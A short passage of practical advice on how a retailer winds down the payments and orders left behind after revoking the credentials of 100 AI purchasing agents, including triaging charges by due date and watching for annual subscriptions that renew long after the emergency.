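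Stopping payments can usually wait an hour or two, because the next charge is often days away. Some cases are more urgent, such as an order that a shop is about to ship or a debit due the next morning, so somebody should check the pending payments early. While engineers revoke credentials, the finance staff can ask the bank to block payees and send each supplier one email saying that none of the 100 agents may place orders any more.

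The retailer then sorts the remaining payees by next charge date and works through the list. An annual subscription that an agent bought in September won't renew until the following September, when the people who handled the emergency may have moved to other jobs.
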